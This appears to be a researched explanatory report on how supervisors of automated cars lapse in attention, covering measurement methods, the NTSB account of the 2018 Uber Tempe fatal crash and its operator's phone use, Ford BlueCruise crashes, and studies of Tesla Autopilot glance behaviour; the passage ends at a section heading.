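# Mind wandering and phone use while supervising automated driving

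## What does supervising an automated car involve, and how are lapses of attention measured?

In supervised automated driving, a system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human watches the road and takes over when needed. Car owners know it as driver assistance, under names such as Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise. Until they trust a car to travel alone, companies developing driverless cars also employ a test operator, often called a safety driver, to supervise it from the driver's seat. Supervision protects people only while the human is attentive, and it is difficult to stay attentive with almost nothing to do. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat, and US investigators have also cited inattentive drivers in fatal crashes of privately owned cars. The lapses of attention considered here are looking away from the road,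 using a phone, and thinking about something else.

### The supervisor's task

SAE International, a society of engineers, publishes the classification of driving automation that US regulators have adopted. The classification has six levels, which divide the driving differently between the driver and the car.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback when the system cannot cope |
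|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1, driver assistance | Human and system | Human | Human |
| 2, partial automation | System | Human | Human |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

Autopilot and BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. A chart in the magazine SAE Update (2022) states the driver's duty at that level: "You must constantly supervise these support features". Some researchers use looser terms. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review from Tufts University, uses "partially automated driving" for Levels 1 to 3, so the studies it covers involve a mixture of systems.

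*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board report on two crashes of Ford cars, describes how Ford's BlueCruise system divides driving between the car and the driver. BlueCruise keeps the car centred in its lane, holds the speed the driver has set, and slows behind slower traffic. On certain mapped highways it lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. The driver must still watch for hazards, and must also watch for errors and omissions by the system, which means judging whether the car is about to deal with what lies ahead.

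That second duty is hard when the driver doesn't know the system's limits. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this limit. An owner who has watched the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic for months has little way of knowing that it may not slow for a stopped car.

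A test operator supervises an automated driving system, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines as a Level 3 to 5 system that performs the complete driving task. While the system is still under development, nobody can assume that it will do this correctly, so the operator's job is close to that of a Level 2 driver. But the owner of a Level 2 car is travelling for private reasons and can switch the system off at will, whereas an operator is at work and is there to monitor the system.

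What they share is a peculiar kind of idleness. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, tie being in or out of the loop to physical control of the vehicle and to the degree of situation monitoring. Both supervisors have given up physical control and must keep up the monitoring, often for hours. *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis of one advanced car on public roads that needed the driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, which at 60 mph is once in two and a half to four hours. Psychologists have studied such tasks since Norman Mackworth's work on radar operators in the 1940s. People get worse at detecting rare signals as a watch goes on, and most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes. (Whether monitoring also slackens over weeks or months of trouble-free use, a pattern known as automation complacency, is a separate question.)

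### Three lapses that can come apart

An off-road glance begins when the driver's eyes leave the road ahead and ends when they return. Phone use means holding a phone, reading or typing on it, or talking through it. Mind wandering, or task-unrelated thought, is thinking about something other than driving. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe it as a general human tendency and review its links to the monitoring of automated systems.

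The three lapses often occur separately, although a driver who texts with the phone in her lap commits all three at once.

Drivers can take their eyes off the road as part of driving. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who looks left because the road is about to curve left, which a simple coding scheme counts as eyes off the road. A glance over the shoulder for overtaking traffic may be recorded as a look at the guardrail because the eyes happened to land there.

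A driver monitoring system (a cabin camera and software that estimate whether the driver is attentive) can also record a driver as watching the road when he is looking at a phone held in front of it. In one of the Ford crashes, in Philadelphia in March 2024, the system recorded the driver's gaze as toward the windshield throughout the last five seconds. A still image from the same camera showed the driver's hand around a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators then seated another person in the same posture in a similar car and had him look at a phone held there, both upright and sideways. The system consistently classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol, so the phone is unlikely to fully explain that crash.

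Drivers can also have their eyes on the road while their minds are elsewhere. In *Measuring Driver Perception*, Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020) had 13 drivers make 91 left turns at busy urban intersections and afterwards asked them to pick out pictures of the road users they had met. The drivers had looked almost directly at 72.8% of the relevant road users, but a minute after the turn they recognised 36.1%. Some of that gap is surely forgetting, and the researchers concede that their recognition test was a weak measure. Still, gaze did not predict which road users a driver would recognise, and drivers recognised 18% of those that had never come within 10 degrees of their line of sight.

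The NTSB distinguishes unintentional disengagement, such as mind wandering, from intentional misuse, such as texting or watching videos. This is a useful starting point, but psychologists also recognise deliberate mind wandering. A bored driver may, for example, choose to think about dinner plans.

### How researchers record them

Cabin video is the main tool for measuring lapses of attention. For *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (2023), Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues lent Level 2 cars to 30 commuters around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks and filmed them. Coders went through the footage frame by frame and marked when drivers started and stopped texting, calling, tuning the radio, using navigation or watching video. On the first pass, painter's tape covered the part of the monitor that showed whether the automation was on, so that the coders' expectations would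 not bias their judgement. More than half of the 670 videos went to at least two coders. Agreement between coders was measured with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It had to reach 0.6 on the raw codes, and it rose above 0.9 once the team grouped the codes by task.

Coding video is slow. The team had the resources to code only two days of each driver's week, and those 297 hours of footage took about a year and a half. Video also doesn't show what drivers are thinking. Cooper and colleagues did log fidgeting, which earlier research associates with mind wandering, but a movement such as touching the chin is weak evidence of what a driver is thinking.

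Eye trackers estimate gaze direction automatically, many times a second. Ahlström and colleagues distinguish between coding a glance by its direction, its target and its purpose. In their example, a driver who intends to go straight on at an intersection glances right, where a cyclist happens to be riding away. The direction is "right", or simply "away from forward", the target is "bicyclist", and the purpose is to check for traffic from the right, as the driver was obliged to do. Only coding by purpose bears on whether the driver was attentive, and it needs a human analyst who knows the traffic rules and the intended route. Software can code direction in real time, which is why so many results are reported as "eyes off road". Changing light disrupts eye trackers, and some researchers use head position instead, a more robust signal that *Investigating the correspondence between driver head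 position and glance location* treats as a useful but imperfect substitute for gaze.

Phone and app records give the exact times of calls, outgoing messages and video streams. They do not show where the driver was looking or whether the phone was in a hand or a cradle. Used alone, they can miss phone use, such as reading a page that has already loaded, and can make a phone that is merely active look like one in use. They are much stronger evidence when combined with video.

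The standard tool for measuring mind wandering is the thought probe, a signal at an unpredictable moment that prompts drivers to report what they were just thinking about. The alternative is to ask after the drive, when people must remember and average. *Mind-Wandering and Driving*, a conference paper, compared the two methods over two 30-minute drives. Some participants answered probes on whether they were thinking about driving, while others estimated afterwards what share of the time their minds had wandered. The probed drivers reported more mind wandering, yet they also responded faster when a car ahead braked. Probes may catch episodes that people later forget, and answering them may also make drivers more alert, which would change the mind wandering being measured. In either case, rates from probes and questionnaires are not directly comparable.

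Physiological measures don't interrupt the driver. *Underload on the Road* describes heart rate, the length and frequency of blinks, and brain waves in the alpha band (8 to 12 cycles a second), which strengthen as attention to the outside world declines. These signals are hard to interpret because most of them change in the same way when a driver is only fatigued by monotony. Heart rate may distinguish the two states. It tends to be higher during mind wandering in laboratory tasks and lower during automated drives, which would suggest fatigue, but this needs replication before anyone relies on it, according to the review. Researchers also use a detection task, in which the driver presses a button whenever a small motor vibrates. In one such experiment on a real highway, drivers responded more slowly with the automation on than off, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated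 session. Slow responses show that attention is low but not what the driver is attending to instead, and the task gives an idle driver something to do.

### One glance pattern, several answers

Even with perfect gaze data, the choice of measure matters a great deal. If a driver looks away for 3 seconds, back at the road for 0.5, and away again for 3, the longest off-road glance is 3 seconds. The total eyes-off-road time, which is the sum of the off-road glances, is 6 seconds out of 6.5, or about 92%. A measure based on single glances doesn't reflect how briefly the driver looked back at the road between them.

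The other Ford crash, in San Antonio in February 2024, nearly fits this pattern. According to the monitoring system, the driver alternated in the last five seconds between looking at the centre screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and at the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds).

| Measure | Invented pattern | San Antonio, last 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Longest off-road glance | 3.0 s | 1.6 s |
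| Mean off-road glance | 3.0 s | 1.3 s |
| Total eyes-off-road time | 6.0 of 6.5 s | 4.0 of 5.0 s |
| Share of time off the road | 92% | 80% |

The US Department of Transportation's voluntary guidelines recommend looking at a built-in device for no more than 2 seconds at a time and 12 seconds in total for a task. No glance in the San Antonio record reached 2 seconds. The period recorded affects this measurement, though, because the 1.4-second glance may have begun before the recording did. The NTSB worked out from earlier alerts that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

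Ford's software rated this driver attentive, with medium to high confidence. It issued an alert only after the driver looked away continuously for 5 seconds, and a 0.2-second look at the road reset the timer, so the invented pattern could repeat indefinitely without an alert. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, also counts repeated glances. Its limit is a total of 10 seconds of looking away within any 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. If the invented pattern continued, it would reach that limit after 11.5 seconds.

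### Where the driving takes place

A naturalistic study uses cameras and vehicle data to record people on their ordinary trips, with no experimenter in the car. This method comes closest to real behaviour but gives researchers the least control. In an instrumented on-road study, researchers usually set the route and ride along, and their presence changes how people behave. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, a hidden person drove while participants experienced the car as automated. The researchers suspected that some of the long off-road glances occurred because participants felt safer knowing a second driver was aboard as a precaution.

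On a test track, researchers can stage a hazard in front of a real car, but without real traffic. In a simulator, they can let the driver crash. Most vigilance research uses simulators, as did 18 of the 20 studies that *Underload on the Road* tabulates. Staging many emergencies keeps drivers unusually alert, but staging only a couple provides too little data. One simulator study with 30 participants and two emergencies per drive found no difference in response between automated and manual driving, but it may have been too small to detect one.

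### Why automated and manual driving are hard to compare

Filming drivers with the system on and with it off doesn't isolate the effect of automation on attention, because drivers decide when to turn it on. SAE Update notes that Level 2 systems typically work in free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather. Drivers feel freer to pick up a phone in those conditions, with or without automation.

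Suppose, as an invented example, that a driver texts 10% of the time on easy roads and 2% of the time on hard ones, whether or not the automation is on. She splits her driving equally between the two kinds of road, and uses the system for 80% of the easy driving and 20% of the hard driving. She then texts during 8.4% of her automated driving and 3.6% of her manual driving. The system appears to more than double her texting even though it has no effect, because she uses it mostly on easy roads, where she texts more anyway.

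Cooper and colleagues compared automated driving with two kinds of manual driving, chosen and instructed. On most days the commuters used the automation as they pleased. On one randomly chosen day a week they were told to leave it off, and the team compared that day with another of similar weather. Drivers used the system less as traffic, weather or roadworks made the road more demanding. They spent more time on side tasks overall with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually, but the difference between automated and instructed manual driving was not statistically significant. Time on side tasks also differed between the two kinds of manual driving. Since the automation was off in both, something else must account for that difference.

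The study leaves the question open. A non-significant difference among 30 drivers does not rule out a real effect, and drivers used the radio more with the automation on than in either kind of manual driving. All the footage came from daylight commutes on interstates, by people whom the researchers had encouraged to use the system. The researchers also discarded 26 videos from days when drivers had been told to drive manually, because the driver had switched the automation on anyway.

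Other researchers try to solve the problem afterwards by matching automated stretches with manual ones on similar roads in similar conditions. Matching can only account for recorded factors, however. A driver may turn on the automation because she is already tired, and records of the road would not show this. In the Utah study, visible tiredness followed a similar pattern to side tasks. It was higher with automation than in manual driving that drivers had chosen, but not detectably higher than on the instructed days. Cooper and colleagues suspect that an unidentified factor influenced both the tiredness and the decision to switch the system on.

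## What was the Tempe test operator doing before the crash, and was she unusual?

Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber test operator in Tempe, spent about a third of her last trip looking at the lower part of the centre console while a television show streamed to her account. She was looking there for most of the six seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. It is much harder to say whether Vasquez was unusual among test operators. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but it checked so rarely that the true number could be far higher.

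The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the crash. NTSB investigators had the car's logs, cabin video, and records that Tempe police obtained from streaming companies.

### The trip

Vasquez, who was 44, began her shift at 7:30 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018. Her car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. About 15 minutes before the drive, while the car was still in Uber's garage, the cabin camera recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it in the bottom of the centre console. That spot was outside the camera's view, below a tablet that operators used to log events for the engineers. Before she reached the public road, she appeared to look toward something there and handle it several times.

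The show streamed without a break from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58, after almost 39 minutes on public roads, so the show must have started about three minutes before she reached them. This means the monotony of this trip can't explain why she put it on. Boredom on earlier trips might explain it, but the NTSB published gaze figures only for the night of the crash.

The route was an 11.2-mile loop, and she was finishing her second lap. The car was moving for 31.5 of the 39 minutes. She spent 34% of that time, about 10.7 minutes, looking down toward the bottom of the console. Her longest unbroken look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of North Mill Avenue during the first lap, about 23.5 minutes before the crash. The NTSB does not give the car's speed during that look, but at the road's 45 mph limit a car travels a third of a mile in 26.5 seconds.

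She did respond to an alert a little over 19 minutes before the crash, which warned her that the automation was disengaging. She took control 3 seconds later, logged the event on the tablet, and switched the automation back on after another 10 seconds. She did not touch the tablet again before the crash.

In about the last 3 minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, about once every 8 seconds. Seven of those looks lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

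Tempe police made a separate count from nine segments of the car's video. According to an Arizona Republic article archived in the AI Incident Database, she looked down toward her right knee 204 times in 11.8 miles, for a total of 6 minutes 47 seconds. That averages 2 seconds a look, the maximum federal guidelines recommend for a single look at a built-in device. A typical look was not especially long, but she looked down very often, and a few looks lasted many seconds.

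Police timed her last look by stepping through the video frame by frame, according to the Phoenix broadcaster KTAR. The police figures differ slightly from the NTSB's.

| Measure | NTSB | Tempe police |
|---|---|---|
| Driving analysed | 31.5 minutes of movement | Nearly 22 minutes |
| Share of time looking down | 34% | 31% |
| Length of the last look down | About 5 s | 4.2 s |
| Eyes back on the road | About 1 s before impact | 0.50 s before impact |

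The two shares are close enough to support each other, but the NTSB and police differ slightly on when Vasquez last looked down. By the NTSB's timing, she looked down before the car's sensors first detected Herzberg. By the police timing, she looked down 4.7 seconds before impact, almost a second after that detection, so she may briefly have had Herzberg in her line of sight without noticing her. By either timing, she looked up too late to stop the car.

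### The last six seconds

This sequence combines the car's log with the NTSB's reading of the cabin video. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down toward the console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
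| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; software classifies her as an unknown object | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a long curve, about 243 feet from the point of impact | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
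| 1.2 | Classification changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | Hold on braking continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown from 40.5 mph | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph; automation disengages | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | Travelling at 37 mph | Brakes |

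The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. It then predicted that she would either stay still or move along the next lane like traffic, and neither prediction put her in the car's path until the last 1.5 seconds before the crash. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

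By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) Uber allowed. For such cases Uber had programmed a one-second hold, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the hold, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The system gave no alert when the hold began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the alert as simultaneous with the hold, but in the car's log it comes at the end. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a crash, Uber had designed the system to slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

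The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's installation disabled whenever the automation was on because both companies thought the two systems' radars would interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 variations and reducing the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. With that system off, the operator was the last safeguard, and she had no warning that the software was failing to identify what was ahead.

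### How long would an attentive operator have had?

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, depending on which of two starting points is used.

The earlier starting point is 5.6 seconds before impact, when the radar detected Herzberg near the median, where the left-turn lanes begin. Nothing blocked the view from the driver's seat, but even an attentive driver might have missed her. The car was still in the curve, about to emerge from beneath a highway overpass, and drivers in a curve don't usually scan outside the travel lane. The later starting point is 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car reached the straight. Herzberg had just entered the left through lane, where a driver looking ahead would normally see her.

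The NTSB then subtracted the time needed for braking. Police tests had found that the car could slow at 0.92 g on that stretch of road, so it could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. Subtracting 2.1 from 5.6 and 3.9 seconds leaves 3.5 and 1.8 seconds. The NTSB gives the second result as 1.9, presumably because it used unrounded figures. Rounded to whole seconds, these are the 4 and 2 seconds.

This method underestimates the time available before braking, because a braking car covers less ground each second than one at full speed. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 44 mph (64.5 feet per second) and 0.92 g (29.6 feet per second squared), that is about 70 feet. From the start of the straight, 243 feet away, the car could have travelled another 173 feet before it had to brake, which takes 2.7 seconds rather than 1.9. From the first radar detection,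 the same calculation gives about 4.3 seconds.

Herzberg was also moving, so a car that slowed without stopping might have reached her path after she was out of the way. That is why Volvo's simulated braking avoided a collision so often, even though it started only 1.4 seconds before impact.

Other assumptions in the estimate favour the imagined driver, who brakes as hard as the road allows, at night, for a person in dark clothes whose bicycle has no reflectors on the side facing the car. Four days after the crash, police placed an officer with a bicycle on Herzberg's path at the same time of night, and another officer driving the crash car could see her from 637 feet. The test shows that the street lighting was adequate, but it is a poor guide to how soon an unsuspecting driver would have reacted, because the officer in the car was going 5 mph and knew what to look for. In the widely shared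 dashboard video, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that they could see considerably better than the video suggests.

As a rough check, Vasquez herself steered about 1 second after looking up and braked about 1.7 seconds after, by the NTSB's timing. Phoenix New Times reported that she told police her hands had been off the wheel and her feet off the pedals, although Uber required operators to hover over both. Even so, a 1.7-second reaction would have just fitted into the NTSB's shorter window. The comparison is imperfect because she looked up to find someone roughly 60 feet away in the headlights, a much more obvious hazard than a figure at 243 feet.

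The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and the calculation supports that. Tempe police went further, calling the crash "entirely avoidable" had she not been distracted, according to HuffPost. HuffPost also cites an analysis in which she could have stopped 42.61 feet short, but that figure is more precise than any estimate of a person's reaction time can justify.

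### What the camera recorded and what investigators inferred

The strongest evidence is about where Vasquez was looking. The cabin camera filmed her face throughout the trip, and two teams who analysed the footage reached similar estimates of how much of the time she was looking down. The camera never showed the phone during the drive, so any account of what she was looking at is an inference.

NTSB investigators found a slot just below the tablet that would have held a phone steady and in good view of the driver, but because of the camera angle they could not confirm that she had used it. Police noted that she sometimes smirked or laughed while looking down, but her hands were out of the frame. IEEE Spectrum adds that she occasionally sang or yawned, though the NTSB found no evidence that fatigue played a part. Smiling and singing are consistent with either watching a talent show or just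 listening to one.

Claims Journal (2018) reported that Hulu's records showed the operator's account playing *The Voice*, a televised singing contest, for 42 minutes, up to about the time of the crash. A CNN article archived in the AI Incident Database adds that her Netflix and YouTube apps were reportedly not in use. The Hulu records don't prove that she was watching the show. They also may not identify which device was playing it, since CNN reported that police found the streaming apps on "one or both" of her phones.

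The evidence is still strong overall. She put a phone in the console, looked toward that spot hundreds of times, and had a show playing for the whole trip. The best explanation is the NTSB's finding that her personal phone visually distracted her "throughout the trip". That finding is less certain than the finding that she wasn't looking at the road, which would be true even if the phone had been switched off.

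Nobody can know what she was thinking about during the other 66% of the time the car was moving. Investigators could not tell whether she was monitoring the traffic or listening to the show.

### Vasquez's own accounts

Vasquez first told NTSB investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving and that her work phone was on the passenger seat. She said she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash.

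The tablet's data are evidence against this. It recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes and displayed nothing that required any. She could still have looked at the route and the car's movement, which the tablet also displayed, without touching the screen. The direction of her gaze is stronger evidence, because the tablet covered the Volvo's own centre screen and the camera recorded her looking well below the tablet, toward where she had put a phone.

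In a later account, Vasquez said that she was only listening to the show and that the phone she was checking was her work phone. Streaming records can't disprove the first claim, because a show streams the same way whether or not anyone watches it. The second claim would fit the cabin video if the phone she placed in the console was her work phone, but it conflicts with her original statement that the work phone was on the passenger seat. She may have made honest mistakes in her first interview, soon after a fatal crash, and the threat of prosecution may have shaped her later account, so neither version deserves much weight where the recordings don't support it.

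If the later account is true and she was checking a work phone, part of the distraction would have come from her job. The lapse would have been about as dangerous, because she would still have been looking away from the road for about 5 seconds at 44 mph. Uber's rules made an exception for official tasks such as navigation, but only on a hands-free device mounted in the car.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide (Streetsblog USA, *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death*, 2020). In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation (Hawkins, *Uber driver in first-ever deadly self-driving crash pleads guilty*).

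### The same loop, alone and rarely checked

Little in Vasquez's employment record suggested she was a risk. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background document from the same investigation, she had passed her training, had no disciplinary record, and had won a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017. Uber awarded the bonus for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, criteria that did not require anyone to check whether she watched the road.

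She had worked for Uber since June 2017, most recently from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. four days a week. She had driven test cars for 234 hours, 152 of them with the automation on. She had completed the crash route, a loop, 73 times, which took about 42 hours, or 18% of her driving time. Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

The human factors consultant Marc Green centres his account in *Death By Uber 1* on the 72 routine laps that preceded the crash, under a system that was bad at detecting pedestrians. He objects that prosecutors charged Vasquez while Uber escaped liability. The NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, citing research from aviation and other industries. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence from Tempe can't confirm it. Investigators would have needed to compare her gaze on early and later laps to show that her monitoring had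 slackened, and their published figures cover a single evening.

Vasquez and her colleagues told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks while the automation was driving. Operators had practised for this in training, on a closed course with motorised dummies. Uber had therefore prepared its operators, though not its software, for someone crossing as Herzberg did.

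When Vasquez joined, each test car carried two operators. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat beside them and recorded unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. It reasoned that the new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and the change let it put more cars on the road. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October, nearly five months before the crash.

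The change removed a second pair of eyes and gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road now and then. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but after the change no colleague was in the car to see an operator pick up a phone.

The cabin camera was the remaining way to monitor operators. Uber told the NTSB that managers checked videos at random, but that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The company could not document how often they happened. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

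Uber covered the phone rule in operators' first week of training, and a poster near the drivers' lounge in Tempe read "It can wait". According to *I'm the Operator*, a Wired feature about Vasquez reprinted by the True Story Award, she drove past a poster with that message as she left the garage that night. She very probably knew the rule. She could also have noticed that managers seldom enforced it, but there is no record of whether she did.

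The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the collision the last link of a long chain, the trade magazine ISHN reported.

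Uber addressed the gaps when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two people in each car again and limited time at the wheel to 4 hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Eighteen colleagues and no rate

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's reviews of cabin video found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Nine received further training and nine lost their jobs. Under Uber's written scale of penalties, the punishment for any physical use of a phone while operating a test car was dismissal, so either some violations were milder or managers did not apply the scale strictly.

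Dividing the 18 operators found using their phones by the 254 who worked in Tempe, which comes to 7%, does not give a valid rate of phone use. The 18 came from Uber's testing group, which ran cars in several cities, while the 254 is the number employed at one site at the time of the crash. Staff also came and went during those months. More importantly, managers reviewed only a small part of the video, and how much they reviewed wasn't recorded. The count leaves out anyone whose video nobody watched, and it doesn't include Vasquez.

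Even if Uber had recorded the share of reviewed operators who were found using a phone, that figure would overestimate phone use among all operators. Managers usually reviewed video because someone had reported a problem, and operators under suspicion are more likely to have broken the rule than operators picked at random.

It is hard to tell from the count how common phone use was. Uber's records would look the same if only 18 operators ever touched a phone and their colleagues reported all of them, or if 150 did it every week and managers happened to catch 18.

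The count also can't be used to tell whether violations became more or less common. For roughly the first half of the period, a second operator in the car could report a colleague's violations. That source of reports largely disappeared after the switch to single operators, so a fall in detected violations might have meant only that fewer people were watching.

Uber's crash history is no better a substitute. Its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Herzberg's death. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a pedestrian vandalised it. The test car struck something in the other two. In one of these, the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, so was evidently paying attention. A long look away from the road usually does no harm, so operators could be inattentive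 much of the time and still have few crashes.

A random sample of Uber's own cabin video could have shown whether Vasquez was unusual. Coders could have measured how long each operator looked down, as the NTSB did for Vasquez, and compared the results with her 34%. The 18 cases show that she was not the only Uber operator to use a phone at the wheel, but not whether looking down for a third of the trip was typical of those who did or extreme even among them.

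### Test drivers at other companies

The evidence from other companies is thinner, and most of it is anecdotal. In 2012 and 2013 Google lent cars that could drive themselves on freeways to employees, who agreed to keep watching the road, and filmed them on their commutes. John Krafcik, chief executive of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, told reporters in 2017 that the videos showed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. This is better evidence than a rumour because his company had the footage. But Waymo was explaining why it had given up on cars that need a human supervisor, so it had good reason to choose the most alarming examples. The employees were also commuters trying out a new system, which makes them more like Level 2 owners than paid operators.

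The technology news site The Information reported in 2018 that a Waymo test operator had fallen asleep on a California freeway and that the vehicle had then hit the median. This is a single press report about one shift. Falling asleep is also a different failure from Vasquez's, because an operator has less control over staying awake than over using a phone.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 of inattentive safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis are also anecdotes. People are more likely to film and share a dozing monitor than an attentive one, so these reports can't show how many monitors are inattentive.

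## Do drivers look away from the road more when the automation is on?

Most comparative studies have found that drivers look away from the road more when using Tesla Autopilot or a similar system than when driving manually. The typical glance away is only slightly longer, but glances of more than 2 seconds are much more common. At 70 mph, a car travels about 205 feet in 2 seconds. It is less clear how much of the change the automation itself causes. The studies also used cars and software from 2022 or earlier, so their results may not apply to the systems now on sale.

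### Autopilot on and off

Several research teams have systematically counted where Tesla drivers look, though no one has published such a count for Uber's operators. In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) had ten people drive a Tesla Model S for a week on their commute along a busy interstate. The drivers used Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with, and coders reviewed video of their faces. The drivers spent 74% of glance time looking at the road ahead, 13% at the instrument panel, and 13% at everything else.

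With Autopilot on, drivers took longer single glances away from the road. Their worst cluster, the run of closely spaced glances with the most total eyes-off-road time, was also longer. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation makes drivers more willing to take long "outlier" glances away from the road. But the drivers chose when to use Autopilot, so easier roads may explain part of the difference.

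Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, reduced this problem by comparing the moments just before and just after a driver switched Autopilot off. The driver, the car and the road stay the same, and the traffic has little time to change. The MIT team had 290 of these disengagements from ordinary highway driving.

The researchers used the recorded glances to build a statistical model with two parts. One part estimates how long a glance lasts, given where the driver is looking and whether Autopilot is on. The other estimates where the driver will look next. Both parts allow for differences between drivers, so one person's habit of looking down is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of Autopilot. Together they can generate artificial sequences of glances, which resembled the real ones. Engineers can use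 these sequences to test safety designs.

Off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on. The most frequent and longest were downward or to the centre stack, the middle of the dashboard where the main screen is. With Autopilot on, 22% of these lasted more than 2 seconds, compared with 4% in manual driving, according to Ulitskaya (2021), in the Cars.com article *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*. (The article wrongly describes the 290 disengagements as 290 drivers, but its percentages agree with other accounts of the MIT work.) Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between off-road glances.

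All 290 disengagements were non-critical, meaning that the driver chose to take over without being forced to by an emergency. The model therefore describes ordinary driving well, but we can't tell from it whether drivers look up in time when the car makes a mistake.

It also affects the comparison in two opposite ways. A driver who has decided to take over has probably started paying more attention already, so the last seconds on Autopilot may understate how much drivers look away mid-journey. After taking over, the driver may be about to change lanes or take an exit, which demands more attention than manual driving usually does. The first effect would make the gap between 22% and 4% too small, and the second would make it too large. It is hard to say which effect is bigger.

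Highways are also the easiest place to look away. *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways* (Anderson, Glaser and Klauer, 2024) examines streets with intersections instead. It compares 439 half-minute recordings with the automation on to 332 with it available but off, matched on factors such as time of day. The drivers were 12 Tesla owners who mostly commuted around Washington, DC. With the automation on, they looked away more often and for more time in total, and their average and longest glances away were longer. Glaser worked for General Motors, which sells a competing system, but the result agrees with what university teams found on highways.

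*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* also reports that its 19 drivers spent more time looking away from the road when the automation was on. Its data come from the same Virginia collection of 50 instrumented cars, so the two studies may share drivers and are not fully independent.

### The change comes at once

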